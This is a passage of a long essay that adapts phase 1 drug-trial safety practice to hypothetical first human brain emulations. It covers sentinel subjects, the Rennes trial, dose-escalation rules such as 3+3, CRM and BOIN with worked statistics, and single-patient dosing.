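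At one hundredth of real time, a subjective day takes more than three months, so reviewers could easily keep up and discuss every hour of it. The difficulty is keeping a trial going for almost eight years. The staff and the outside monitor would probably change, and the sentinel's family would age by eight years while the sentinel aged by a month. The sponsor would have strong reasons to shorten the window or start a second emulation before it closed. Computers would also get faster, and operators might want to speed up the sentinel halfway through, which would change the level being tested.

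A protocol can meet both needs by setting a minimum for each clock and pausing the sentinel while people review its case:

time between starts = *window* ÷ *speed factor* + *review time*

where the window is in subjective time and the other two are in clock time. For a sentinel that runs for ten subjective minutes at 1/32 of real time, the window takes 5 hours 20 minutes, and a five-day review accounts for nearly all the delay. Slow running therefore costs little at the first few levels. It becomes expensive when windows last for subjective days.

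Running the sentinel faster than real time, with frequent pauses, saves time only if staff review less. Suppose operators ran it at 100 times real time for one subjective day, which takes about 14 minutes, and then paused it until the next morning while staff studied the record. The window would take 28 days, the same as at real time, and staff would have much less chance of stopping anything that went wrong during each 14-minute run.

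Watching a volunteer for a month after he takes a tablet adds nothing to his dose, but an emulation's exposure is the run itself. Investigators can therefore look for late harms only by running the emulation for longer, which takes it to a higher dose level. Pausing it doesn't help, because nothing develops while its simulated time stands still. The best rule may be that no other emulation runs for longer in total than the sentinel already has, with the sentinel still well at the end of that time. At Rennes, a rule like this would have stopped six people from going past a total of 200 mg together. If the laboratory had guaranteed the sentinel running time outside the trial, the sentinel would get further ahead during that time, and staff could learn from the period without testing it.

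### Starting several copies at once

Starting several copies of an emulation together would let a laboratory compare settings and save time, since five wakings of, say, eight computing hours each would take 40 hours in sequence. But it would also repeat, in a worse form, the mistake that a sentinel prevents. The six volunteers at Rennes had different bodies, and one had no symptoms, whereas five copies from one snapshot have the same faults. If their inputs and random numbers also match, the runs are identical, so the extra four would teach the team nothing and might quintuple the suffering.

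Short real-time gaps between starts hardly help. Suppose operators start five copies an hour apart at 1/32 of real time, and an error in the model causes a seizure after eight subjective minutes. When the last copy starts, the first has lived for seven and a half subjective minutes and seems well. Half a subjective minute later it has a seizure, and the staff pause all five. The other four avoid the seizure, but they have no healthy life to return to, as volunteers do when doctors stop dosing them. They are a few subjective minutes from the same seizure, and nobody can safely resume them until someone finds the error. The second copy should therefore wait until the first has finished its run and people have reviewed it, whether or not a copy counts as a new subject.

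### Who can start the next run

At Rennes, Bial and Biotrial decided together when to raise the dose. Two volunteers on 10 mg had episodes of blurred vision, which the investigator and the trial's monitoring committee judged not relevant. They may have been right, since nobody on higher doses reported blurred vision before the accident. But the people making such judgements shouldn't all have an interest in continuing the trial. EMA requires the decision-making group to put its conclusion in writing before a trial moves to its next stage. It also requires the protocol to state how each member is connected to the sponsor, and suggests including experts from outside the study. In the muscular dystrophy trial, an outside committee had to review the data before the dose could rise. Any serious event that the treatment might have caused also paused enrolment until the committee had reviewed the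 data.

For emulations, an outside committee should decide on every start, including a second run at the same level. It would need at least a neurologist, someone who understands the simulation software, and a person chosen by the donor. Any member of staff, the outside monitor or the emulation itself should be able to pause a run without asking the committee. If the committee doesn't meet, no run should start. At Biotrial on the morning of 11 January, by contrast, the volunteers got their doses because nobody had decided against it.

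Software can enforce some of the staggering between runs, which is harder to do with a drug supply. The committee could hold the key to an encrypted snapshot and release it for one run at a time. A dishonest laboratory could save an unencrypted state once a run had begun, so the key mainly protects against starting the next run too hastily.

D'Autume and Duhamel named a second major failing at Rennes, after the failure to find out how the first man was. Nobody told the other volunteers that he was in hospital or asked whether they still wanted to take part, as French law required. An emulation can't be told this before it is started, so if the sentinel comes to harm, the laboratory should tell every donor whose brain it hasn't yet scanned and let them withdraw. For donors who have already died, somebody they appointed would have to decide.

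### Reports between laboratories

The third failing was that Bial and Biotrial did not tell the regulator until 14 January, four days after the man went into hospital. The duty to report at once exists partly to protect volunteers in other trials of the same kind. If a second laboratory were running an emulation with the same fault at 100 times real time, that emulation would live through 400 subjective days during a four-day delay.

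The response to Rennes shows that a warning from one trial can disrupt others. According to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH)*, the FDA put a hold on all clinical studies of FAAH-blocking drugs. A trial of a different company's drug for social anxiety stopped from January to December 2016. The hold was reasonable when nobody knew the cause, but the fault turned out to be in Bial's molecule and not in the whole class. Many of the paused trials never finished.

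Emulation laboratories could set up a shared register before the first human run. Within hours of any event serious enough to end a run, a laboratory would record it there, along with the versions of its scanning method, neuron models and simulation software. Laboratories using the same components would then pause until someone had found the cause. Their emulations may have more in common than two drugs of one class, since teams often reuse each other's code, and a single wrong value in a shared file would affect them all. Pausing also does less harm than in medicine, where patients may lose a treatment that helps them, although a long pause would still separate an emulation from the people it knows. The register should also include uneventful runs, because a committee that reads only about failures can't tell how common they are.

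Companies will resist sharing the version list because it reveals how they work. The ANSM committee wanted an international debate on sharing data from current and past first-in-human trials, despite industrial property rights, because comparing products would protect volunteers. Laboratories could send the technical details only to the outside committees and publish the rest. That would work only if each laboratory had to join the register before its committee could approve a start.

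### Whether the sentinel is a means of protecting others

Investigators in ordinary trials have a good answer to the objection that they endanger the sentinel to protect the rest of the cohort. The sentinel would have taken the same dose anyway, and going first adds no risk. It may even lower the risk, since the whole staff is watching one person. Suppose that a drug will injure everyone who takes it and that six people have volunteered. If they start together, all six will be injured. If they draw lots to decide who goes first, and the staff stop after the first injury, each has a one in six chance of being injured. All six have reason to prefer the draw, including the one who loses it. Volunteers in ordinary trials have also agreed to the risk, are paid, and can leave, and an ethics committee has judged the risk small enough for what the trial would teach.

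The reply is much weaker for an emulation that exists only because of the trial. The draw is fair in a drug trial because the six people already exist and would otherwise all take the drug. Before the first run there are no emulations, and the surest way to protect the later ones is not to start them, so protecting them can't justify creating the sentinel. The knowledge gained from the run, or the eventual value of emulation to other people, might justify it, but then the sentinel would have been created for the benefit of others.

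Creating someone seems to bring duties that a barely worthwhile life doesn't meet, and it is hard to see how a sentinel's ten-minute life in a test would meet them. One objection is that the sentinel has no complaint, because it would never have lived without the trial, and creating it has not made it worse off as long as its life is worth living. Philosophers call the puzzle behind this objection the non-identity problem. But the same reasoning would excuse a couple who had a child in order to test drugs on it, provided the child's life was tolerable overall, and few people would accept that.

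If the emulation is the same person as the donor, the donor's consent helps justify the run, and the usual defence of ordinary trials, that the participant volunteered, mostly applies. If the emulation is someone new, the donor is more like a parent enrolling a child. American rules generally let parents enrol a healthy child in research that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is minimal, and the risk of a first waking is clearly more than minimal.

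A protocol can recover part of the justification. It could limit the first waking to the time the emulation needs to become calm, understand its situation and say whether it wants to go on. An emulation that agrees to later runs is then a volunteer in its own right, provided that refusing wouldn't mean being switched off. The laboratory could also ask several prospective donors to draw lots for whose emulation runs first, since they already exist. But if an emulation is a new person, the donors who draw lots won't bear the risk.

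## Rules for going up and the point at which to stop

After a sentinel finishes its run, the outside committee studies the record and decides whether the next run may go to a higher level. Drug investigators write the rule for this decision into the protocol before anyone takes the drug, so that nobody can change it to suit the results. Most of these rules come from cancer trials, and we can work out from their arithmetic how each would behave with emulations.

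### The 3+3 rule

The imaginary cancer trial that stopped at 60 mg followed the 3+3 rule, the most common escalation rule. Investigators treat three patients at a level and go up if none has a dose-limiting toxicity. If one does, they treat three more at the same level and go up only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at a level have a dose-limiting toxicity, the investigators stop and name the level below as the maximum tolerated dose. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces the rule to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. In the version it describes, patients start one at a time, at least a week apart.

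Let *p* be the true chance that a subject at some level has a dose-limiting event. Three subjects all escape with probability (1 − *p*)³. Exactly one of the three has an event with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the three extra subjects then all escape with probability (1 − *p*)³. Adding the two routes gives

chance of going up = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

If *p* is 0.1, this is 0.729 + 0.177, or about 91 percent. The table compares the 3+3 rule with two simpler ones.

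| True harm rate | 3+3 goes up | Three clean runs needed: goes up | One clean run needed: goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 86% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 73% | 90% |
| 20% | 71% | 51% | 80% |
| 30% | 49% | 34% | 70% |
| 50% | 17% | 13% | 50% |

*A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, a thyroid cancer trial, reports that the 3+3 rule has a more than 95 percent chance of raising the dose when the harm rate is 5 percent, and a less than 5 percent chance when it is 70 percent. Between those rates, the rule is poor at separating safe doses from harmful ones. At a harm rate of 30 percent, the chance of going up is close to 50 percent.

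Because emulations should start one at a time, a committee might prefer to go up after each run without an event and stop at the first event. But with only one subject per level, a level that harms 30 percent of subjects would pass 70 percent of the time. In that case the rule is less strict than 3+3, even though 3+3 can continue after an event.

The 3+3 rule has other faults. Investigators who use it ignore what they learned at other doses and never state what rate of harm they would accept, according to Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. In effect they aim for a rate between about 17 and 26 percent, according to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives 20 to 33 percent as the usual target when investigators state one. Patients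 with advanced cancer may accept that risk, but a committee that adopted the same target for emulations would be planning for about one in five, or more, to experience something like terror or the loss of speech.

### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method, first published in 1990, uses the results from every level. Before the trial, clinicians write down their best guess of the harm rate at each level. Statisticians fit a curve with one or two adjustable numbers to these guesses, called the skeleton, and each new result shifts the curve. The next subject gets the level whose estimated harm rate is nearest to a target agreed beforehand.

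Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses and a target harm rate of 33 percent. Its skeleton of guessed harm rates was 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 percent, based on data from China, where doctors already used a related drug. A simplified version shows how the method works. Let the harm rate at each dose be its skeleton value raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, the clinicians guessed right. If it is 2, the drug is safer than they thought, and if it is ½, it is more harmful. In real trials, *a* can take any positive value and a computer does the calculations, but suppose that these three values are the only possibilities and are equally likely at the start.

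Three patients take the lowest dose, and none has a dose-limiting toxicity. If *a* is ½, the harm rate at that dose is the square root of 0.05, about 22 percent, so the chance that none of the three has a toxicity is 47 percent. If *a* is 1, the chance is 86 percent, and if it is 2, the chance is 99 percent. Dividing each chance by their sum gives the three values of *a* new probabilities of 20, 37 and 43 percent. Averaging the three curves with these weights gives the new estimate of the harm rate at each dose.

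| Level | Estimated harm rate before the trial | After three clean patients at level 1 | After one harmed patient among three at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 14% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 49% | 43% | 55% |

After three patients at level 1 with no dose-limiting toxicities, the estimate nearest to 33 percent is the 28 percent at level 4, so the method would skip levels 2 and 3 and give the next patients level 4. In the real trial, which used a different curve, the method selected level 5. The investigators rejected that dose and gave the next three patients level 3. One of them had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the method then selected level 4, as the simplified version does. The trial ended after 18 patients. Four of the 12 patients who took level 4 had dose-limiting toxicities, and the investigators named that dose the maximum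 tolerated dose.

The method usually does better than 3+3 in comparisons, and real trials provide some support. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 trials and found that an average of nine patients received doses above the maximum tolerated dose in trials using 3+3, compared with four in trials using a modified version of the method. Only six trials used the modified version, so the comparison is rough. Many trialists now add a rule against skipping untested levels, which would have prevented the leap in the leukaemia trial without anyone having to object.

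For emulations, the main weakness is the skeleton, the set of risk estimates made before the trial starts. The leukaemia team could base it on data from patients in China, whereas an emulation team would have only data from emulated mice and its own opinions. With three or four subjects, the estimates would still mostly reflect those opinions.

### Fixed boundaries and late harm

The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, gets much of the same benefit without a curve. Investigators compare the harm rate seen so far at the current level with two fixed boundaries. According to *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries*, they go up one level if the rate is at or below the lower boundary, go down one if it is above the upper boundary, and otherwise stay. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the formulas. If φ is the target and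 φ₁ is the highest rate that the investigators would consider needlessly low, the lower boundary is

ln[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

In the BOIN design, the lower boundary is the observed event rate that fits the target rate, φ, and a lower rate, φ₁, equally well. Anything below that boundary fits φ₁ better, so investigators can go up. The upper boundary is set the same way, using φ and φ₂, the lowest rate that the investigators consider too harmful. φ₁ and φ₂ are usually 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. For a target of 30 percent, they are 18 and 42 percent, and the boundaries are 23.6 and 35.9 percent. Investigators would therefore go up after no events in three subjects or one in six, stay after one in three or two in six, and go down after two in three. Under 3+3, two in six would end the trial. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan,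 Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the design as simple to run and statistically sound compared with its competitors.

A committee for emulations would want a much lower target. With a target of 5 percent, the boundaries fall to 3.9 and 5.9 percent. After a single event, the committee could not go up until 25 other subjects at that level had finished without one. But a lower target does not slow the trial before the first event. The observed rate is then zero, which is below any boundary, so the committee could go up after one clean run.

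Another version deals with harm that appears late. In *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab*, a kidney cancer trial, investigators watched each patient for nine weeks but could enrol new ones before the earlier patients had finished. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* explains that the dose decision depends partly on how much of the follow-up period patients have completed. If one patient is three weeks in and another six, their combined follow-up equals that of one patient who has finished. With more follow-up, investigators can raise the dose more readily.

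Giving partial credit for unfinished follow-up would be a poor choice for the first emulations. Suppose a learning fault sends an emulation into constant firing after eight subjective hours. At seven hours it would look perfectly well, and this method would credit it with seven-eighths of a clean run. Drug investigators accept that risk because patients are waiting and delay costs money. A paused emulation loses almost nothing by waiting, so its committee can let the sentinel finish. The temptation to hurry would come later, when long observation windows have to run on slow hardware.

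### Levels that nobody can rank

All of these rules require the levels to be ranked in a single order, and emulation levels with several settings can't always be ranked that way. In trials that combine two drugs, a high dose of both is surely at least as harmful as a low dose of both, but investigators may not know whether a high dose of the first with a low dose of the second is worse than the reverse. Statisticians call this a partial order. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* works through an example with three drugs. The investigators list complete orders that are consistent with what they know, apply the continual reassessment method under each, and use the results to judge which order fits best.

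A trial might have four levels: two subjective minutes at 1/32 of real time (A), ten at that speed (B), two at real time (C), and ten at real time (D). If duration is measured in subjective time, A is the lowest level and D the highest, but either B or C could be the more harmful of the two. If the designers expect harm rates of 2, 5, 15 and 30 percent from the lowest level to the highest, the results at B and C can help settle their order. Suppose one of two subjects at B has a dose-limiting event and neither of two at C does. The probability of this result is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.95², or 0.23, if B is worse, and 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.85², or 0.07, if C is worse. The order with B above C is now more than three times as likely, so the committee would explore C before returning to B.

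Four subjects are enough to favour one order here because there are only two possible orders. With three settings at three values each, there are 27 levels and an enormous number of possible orders, so designers would have to pick a few that seemed plausible. Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues (2022), in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method*, designed a cancer trial this way, varying the schedule as well as the drugs. They note that such methods are still rarely used in practice.

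### Which rule to use

The partial-order method suits emulated animals best. Statisticians developed it for dose variables like these, and a laboratory could scan enough mice for the results to correct the designers' guesses. It also works with subjects one at a time, because investigators can update the continual reassessment method after any number of patients, as *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* notes. A team without a statistician could reasonably use BOIN instead if it raised only one setting.

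A simpler rule would be better for the first human emulations. The committee would go up one level at a time, and only after the planned number of subjects had each completed the whole observation window without a dose-limiting event. Any such event would halt all runs at that level and above until someone had found the cause. This resembles the European rule for healthy volunteers, under which a single serious reaction stops dosing. The committee would not need to estimate the risk at each level beforehand. The drawback is that a trial may end over an event that had little to do with the level, such as panic after bad news about a relative. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a formula that allows for some number of terrified emulations.

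The committee would still have to choose how many clean subjects to ask for, and the numbers are discouraging.

### How little a few clean runs prove

If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent subjects all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A very high rate would make a clean record unlikely, so statisticians ask how high *p* could be before the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

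1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Subjects, none harmed | The harm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. They also use the formula to plan studies. For example, up to 31 percent of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients given an added protective treatment had no hearing loss, that would be enough to show, with 90 percent confidence, that the treatment had brought the rate below 31 percent. The 3/*n* rule is an approximation for larger trials and doesn't work for one subject, where it gives an upper limit of 300 percent on the harm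 rate.

The bound of 95 percent on the harm rate after one successful run is a worst case. Someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would estimate it at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean subjects, which is 33 percent after one and 20 percent after three. Drug developers usually know how similar drugs behaved, so their small trials are less alarming than the table suggests. The first emulation team would have no earlier human emulations to look at, and early versions of complicated software usually fail, so any optimism would have to come from the animal work.

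In practice the evidence would be weaker than the formula implies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, and for how long, before concluding anything from a clean record. If staff catch only half of the dose-limiting events, six clean subjects show only that the rate is below about 79 percent. Copies from one scan don't count as independent subjects, so six clean copies may show only that it is below 95 percent. Whenever engineers repair the model, the earlier results apply to a version no longer in use, so strictly the count should go back to zero. A committee could keep some of the earlier evidence if the repair was small and well understood, but early teams will often make large repairs that they only partly understand.

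A small trial is good at catching faults that harm nearly everyone. A fault that harms nine emulations in ten would show in the first run 90 percent of the time, so one carefully observed sentinel is very valuable. The drugs tested at Northwick Park and Rennes did this kind of harm, making six of six and five of six volunteers ill, and a wrong value in shared emulation software might too. But a fault that harms one emulation in twenty would go unseen in the sentinel and the next dozen subjects about half the time, and a first trial is unlikely to have the 59 donors needed to rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

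### When the danger lies in the middle

Partial fidelity may be worse than either extreme, because an emulation in that state might be able to suffer without working properly. To see what a hump like this does to an escalation rule, suppose that a trial has five levels with true harm rates of 0, 5, 40, 30 and 5 percent, and that the team uses 3+3 without knowing these rates. The chance of reaching the last level is the product of the chances of passing the other four:

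1 × 0.973 × 0.309 × 0.494 = 0.149

*AplusB*, a web application for designing such trials, takes the same approach and calculates the probability of every path a trial could follow. For these five levels, the paths end as follows.

| Level | True harm rate | Chance that the trial reaches it | Chance that the team names it the maximum tolerated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 100% | 67% |
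| 3 | 40% | 97% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 15% | 14% |

Two-thirds of trials stop at level 3 and recommend level 2. The team has then missed a good level, and an average of 2.4 subjects have had dose-limiting events at level 3, but nobody will go on running emulations there. The 15 percent of trials that recommend level 3 are much worse. They pass level 3 by luck and stop at level 4, so the team believes level 3 is the highest safe level when it is the most dangerous of the five.

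Trials that reach level 5 can mislead too, even when their recommendation is right. A team gets there only if it has seen at most one event at level 3 and one at level 4, so its records look reassuring. Anyone who assumes that harm rises with the dose would then regard all the lower levels as safe, and the continual reassessment method builds in this inference. In the simplified version, three subjects without an event at level 5, with no other data, would lower the estimated harm rate at level 3 from 19 percent to 7 percent, although the true rate in this example is 40 percent.

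The same inference could harm an emulation that is already running. When a patient tolerates a drug badly, the doctor can usually lower the dose without much worry. But if staff responded to mild distress at level 5 by switching off some of the emulation's systems, they might move it into level 4 or 3. The safe response is to pause, and staff shouldn't move the emulation to a lower level unless someone has tested that level.

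Wheeler and colleagues advise statisticians to simulate a trial many times before it starts, including under unlikely patterns of harm, such as several mild doses followed by a very harmful one. Designers of emulation trials should also simulate patterns in which harm rises and then falls at the highest levels. The partial-order method could help too, because it lets designers include an order in which the middle levels are the worst. The team would then recognise this pattern sooner, but only after some subjects had suffered at those levels.

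### Whether a team could jump over the middle

If the middle levels were the worst, a team that went up in steps would expose emulations to them only to reach a safer level. With the invented rates, one run at each of levels 3, 4 and 5 has a 60 percent chance of producing at least one dose-limiting event, compared with 5 percent for going directly from level 2 to level 5. Trialists ban skipping levels because they expect milder effects at a lower level to warn them of what the next one will do, but that assumption would fail here.

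The trouble is that the team would have to know about the safe level before trying it. Let *q* be the committee's confidence that level 5 is as safe as in the example. Suppose that otherwise harm keeps rising and level 5 harms 90 percent of subjects. The chance of harm from a jump is then

0.05*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)

For this to be no more than 10 percent, *q* has to be at least 94 percent. Theory alone could hardly justify that much confidence. The team would need to see the same hump in emulated animals of several species and understand what caused it. Even then, the committee could stay at level 2, and would need a good reason to go to level 5.

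Skipping steps can cause harm. The FDA's guidance on cancer drugs, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), notes that some drugs cause serious early reactions that weaken or disappear with later doses, and it suggests considering a gradual increase in the same patient. Waking may be similar. An emulation that has already woken twice for a minute and remembers that nothing terrible happened might find ten minutes much easier than one that has never woken. It would lose this advantage if the operators reset it between runs.

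A team can join the brain's regions under simulated anaesthesia and fix fidelity before the first run. This avoids waking anyone at an intermediate level, and the team doesn't have to skip levels to do it. With both measures available, it is hard to think of a case in which a first human emulation should jump to an untested waking level.

### The maximum tolerated level and who judges it

A protocol could define the maximum tolerated level as the highest level at which the rate of dose-limiting events stays within a preset limit, provided that every lower level staff might use has also met the limit. The second condition, which drug trials don't need, would keep an emulation team from assuming that level 3 is tolerated because level 5 is.

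Who classifies the events can affect how far the dose rises. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of rViscumin, an experimental cancer drug, in which the eleventh patient had severe weakness at 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, and the investigators counted it as a dose-limiting toxicity. Fifteen patients later, another patient had one at 4,800. The safety committee then decided that the earlier event should not count because the weakness had passed within a day, and gave the next patient 5,600. The committee may have been right about the weakness, but the dose went up after a second harm because the first no longer counted. The trial settled on 5,600 after treating 37 patients, with an estimated harm rate of 16 percent and a confidence interval from 6 to 44 percent.

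An emulation team could downgrade an episode of terror that eased after two subjective minutes. The protocol should allow only people outside the laboratory to downgrade an event, and only before the next run starts.

FDA recommends asking cancer patients to report their own symptoms, and warns that even mild ones, such as persistent diarrhoea, can matter a great deal to someone who takes a drug for months. An emulation's own account should weigh heavily for the same reason. Mild boredom or a constant sense that the room is slightly wrong would not end a ten-minute run, but could make a subjective year unbearable. However, an emulation that operators reset after each run can't compare levels, and one that fears being switched off may claim to be fine. The emulation, the outside monitor and the committee should therefore each be able to declare a level not tolerated, and all three should have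 to agree before it is called tolerated. The donor could also set a stricter limit than the committee's beforehand, but a looser one should carry no weight, because the risk falls on the emulation.

### A healthy donor and a dying one

The acceptable limit also depends on what the emulation gains. Suppose that a future scanner leaves the brain intact and a healthy volunteer donates a scan. The copy has no illness for the run to treat, the donor's life continues without it, and the laboratory creates it to learn something. The copy is at best in the position of a healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial, so the limit should be close to zero.

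A dying donor's case for accepting the same terms as cancer patients depends on how likely the emulation is to continue the donor's life. Carboncopies Foundation says that whether emulation ensures survival without harm or suffering depends on foundational choices in the philosophy of mind. Preservation or revival may also fail. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, they gave a 38 percent chance that current preservation methods, even perfectly executed, would lose the information needed for revival, and a 26 percent chance that nobody would ever develop a method of revival, even if one was possible. They presumably have more faith in the idea than most people. One of them added that "death is not all or nothing", and a donor might value an emulation that kept half of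 who they were. But an emulation damaged in this way may also be the kind that suffers most.

Ethicists call it therapeutic misconception when participants mistake a trial for treatment. It is common among cancer patients in phase 1 trials, and a dying donor who has read about digital immortality would be especially prone to it. The committee shouldn't raise the limit just because the donor is desperate.

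The difference between the two cases also shrinks once the emulation is awake, because the healthy donor's copy may want to go on living as much as the dying donor's does. For both, a longer run means a higher dose level but also more life. The donor's situation can therefore affect whether to start the emulation, but decisions about later runs should depend mostly on what the emulation wants. It may reasonably accept more risk for another year of life than a committee would have accepted for it at the start.

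### The lowest level that is enough

Cancer researchers have been moving away from the maximum tolerated dose. The FDA explains that this approach suited older chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually killed more of the tumour and patients had few alternatives. Newer drugs act on particular molecules, and a dose well below the maximum may work as well with fewer side effects. Patients also take these drugs for months or years, but investigators looking for the maximum follow them only briefly. The chosen dose can therefore be needlessly high, and people may be unable to stay on it.

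FDA's *Project Optimus* aims to change this. The best-known case is sotorasib, a lung cancer drug that the agency approved in 2021 at 960 mg a day, the highest dose tested. Blood levels were much the same at far lower doses, and the agency required the company to test 240 mg after approval. The 2024 guidance recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The trial has to be large enough to judge safety and activity at each dose, but not to prove that one dose is better. Investigators can also add patients to lower doses that have already passed, which is called backfilling. As of September 2026 the project still listed this guidance as its most recent, but statisticians have continued to build designs for it. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) combines backfilling with a way of handling late harm.

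For a first emulation, the lowest level at which researchers can answer the question the run is meant to address is a better goal than the highest tolerated level. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways of testing an emulation. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings from the living brain that the modellers did not use, or they can put it in a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the original's. If the donor had been recorded under anaesthesia, researchers could do the first test in a sedated run of a few minutes, without waking the emulation. Testing whether it can recall the donor's childhood requires waking it, perhaps for a quarter of an hour. No scientific question about whether the emulation works seems to require the longest run it can tolerate.

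It would be a mistake for a first emulation team to copy the guidance's randomized comparison of doses. In a drug trial, a few hundred extra patients may spare many thousands of later patients a bad dose. The team has no such large group to protect, and each extra arm means running more emulations at levels chosen for comparison. It could compare levels in mice instead, and in humans only if human runs became common.

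The guidance also assumes that the person taking the risk gets the benefit, and this is where emulation differs most from medicine. In the Emma story, the company tests which states make her most useful, and finds that for much office work she performs best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. This is a kind of dose optimisation, but for the company's benefit. A protocol based on the lowest sufficient level therefore has to specify the purpose and whom it serves. Once an emulation has a life of its own, the lowest level that serves the laboratory's purpose may be far too little for the emulation, which may want the speed, companionship and running time that make a life worth having.

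The trial should end when the team has its answer, even if no run has gone wrong and higher levels remain. It should also end if a dose-limiting event occurs at the lowest waking level, because there is no lower waking level to return to, or if the same kind of event recurs after a repair, because the recurrence shows that the team doesn't understand the fault. The FDA wants protocols to state in advance what investigators will do in each such case, from pausing to abandoning the trial. An emulation protocol would also have to state what happens after the trial to any emulation that is well and wants to continue.

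## One subject at a time when each emulation is an individual

Escalation rules depend on counting subjects, but a first emulation team may have only one or two. Each human scan would cost a great deal, and each emulation might be a person with a claim on the laboratory after the trial. Doctors sometimes face a similar shortage. In some cancer trials, they give each dose to a single patient and then raise that patient's dose. For a few children with very rare mutations, they have made drugs intended for one patient each.

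### Raising the dose within one patient

In a conventional cancer trial, patients stay on the dose they started with or move down. Many of them get too little of the drug to affect their tumour, and the investigators learn little about how much patients differ. *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) proposed letting patients move up as well. One patient starts at each dose. If a course causes no more than mild side effects, the patient's next course is at a higher dose. A moderate side effect keeps the dose where it is, and a dose-limiting one lowers it. The single-patient stage ends at the first dose-limiting side effect or the second moderate one, and the trial then continues in groups of three to six.

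The team fitted a mathematical model to 20 real trials of nine drugs and used it to simulate each trial a thousand times under each design. The averaged results show the drawbacks of each design change.

| Design | Patients per trial | Worst side effect mild or none | Worst side effect severe or life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional groups of three to six | 39.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| One patient per level, own dose never raised | About 24 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
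| One patient per level, own dose raised | 24.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| The same, with doses doubling at first | 21.2 | 4.8 | 9.4 |

Enrolling one patient at each dose level cuts the size of the trial by about two-fifths without harming more people. If investigators also raise each patient's own dose, nearly two more patients per trial have a severe reaction, because every patient approaches their own limit. People with advanced cancer may accept that risk because a higher dose might shrink the tumour, but a higher dose offers an emulation only more time or more to do.

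Accelerated titration became common. In *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, 42 percent of the 84 trials used it, against 49 percent for 3+3, and investigators at the US National Cancer Institute used two of Simon's designs in *Phase 1 studies of the indenoisoquinolines LMP776 and LMP744*. But accelerated titration isn't clearly the best choice. The simulations in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* favour a rival method that limits the estimated chance of giving the next patient too high a dose.

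Simon's model is useful for emulations because it separates three causes that a trial with one subject mixes together:

severity = ln(*dose* + α × *earlier doses*) + *sensitivity* + *chance*

Here α is the weight of everything the patient took before, sensitivity is a fixed trait of the patient, and chance varies from one course to the next. A large α would mean substantial cumulative harm, which only three of the 20 trials showed. Sensitivity can differ widely between patients. In the team's worked example, a typical patient could reasonably take dose level 16 or 17, a more sensitive one 14 or 15, and a less sensitive one 19. Each level is 40 percent above the last, so the less sensitive patient's dose is about four to five times the more sensitive patient's. If the less sensitive patient were the only subject, the investigators would choose a dose too high for most people.

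### Drugs made for one child

In early 2018, doctors in Boston began treating a girl who had Batten's disease, an inherited illness that destroys the nervous system in childhood. One of her two mutations was unique to her family. The doctors designed milasen, a short synthetic strand of genetic material, to correct the error that mutation caused, and gave her the first dose within a year of first contact.

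Nobody had taken milasen before, so the girl's own lower doses had to take the place of an earlier cohort. The team modelled its plan on nusinersen, an approved drug with the same chemistry, and tested milasen in rats. At the higher doses many rats had weak hind legs for about a day, so the doctors knew what to look for. They injected 3.5 mg into the girl's spinal fluid and raised the dose about every two weeks until it reached 42 mg on day 82. She had no serious side effects in the first year, and EEG recordings showed that her seizures had become less than half as frequent. Scans showed that her brain was still shrinking, as it had been for three years. The doctors could compare her only with her own past, so they couldn't tell how fast her brain would have shrunk without the drug. She died in 2021, aged ten.

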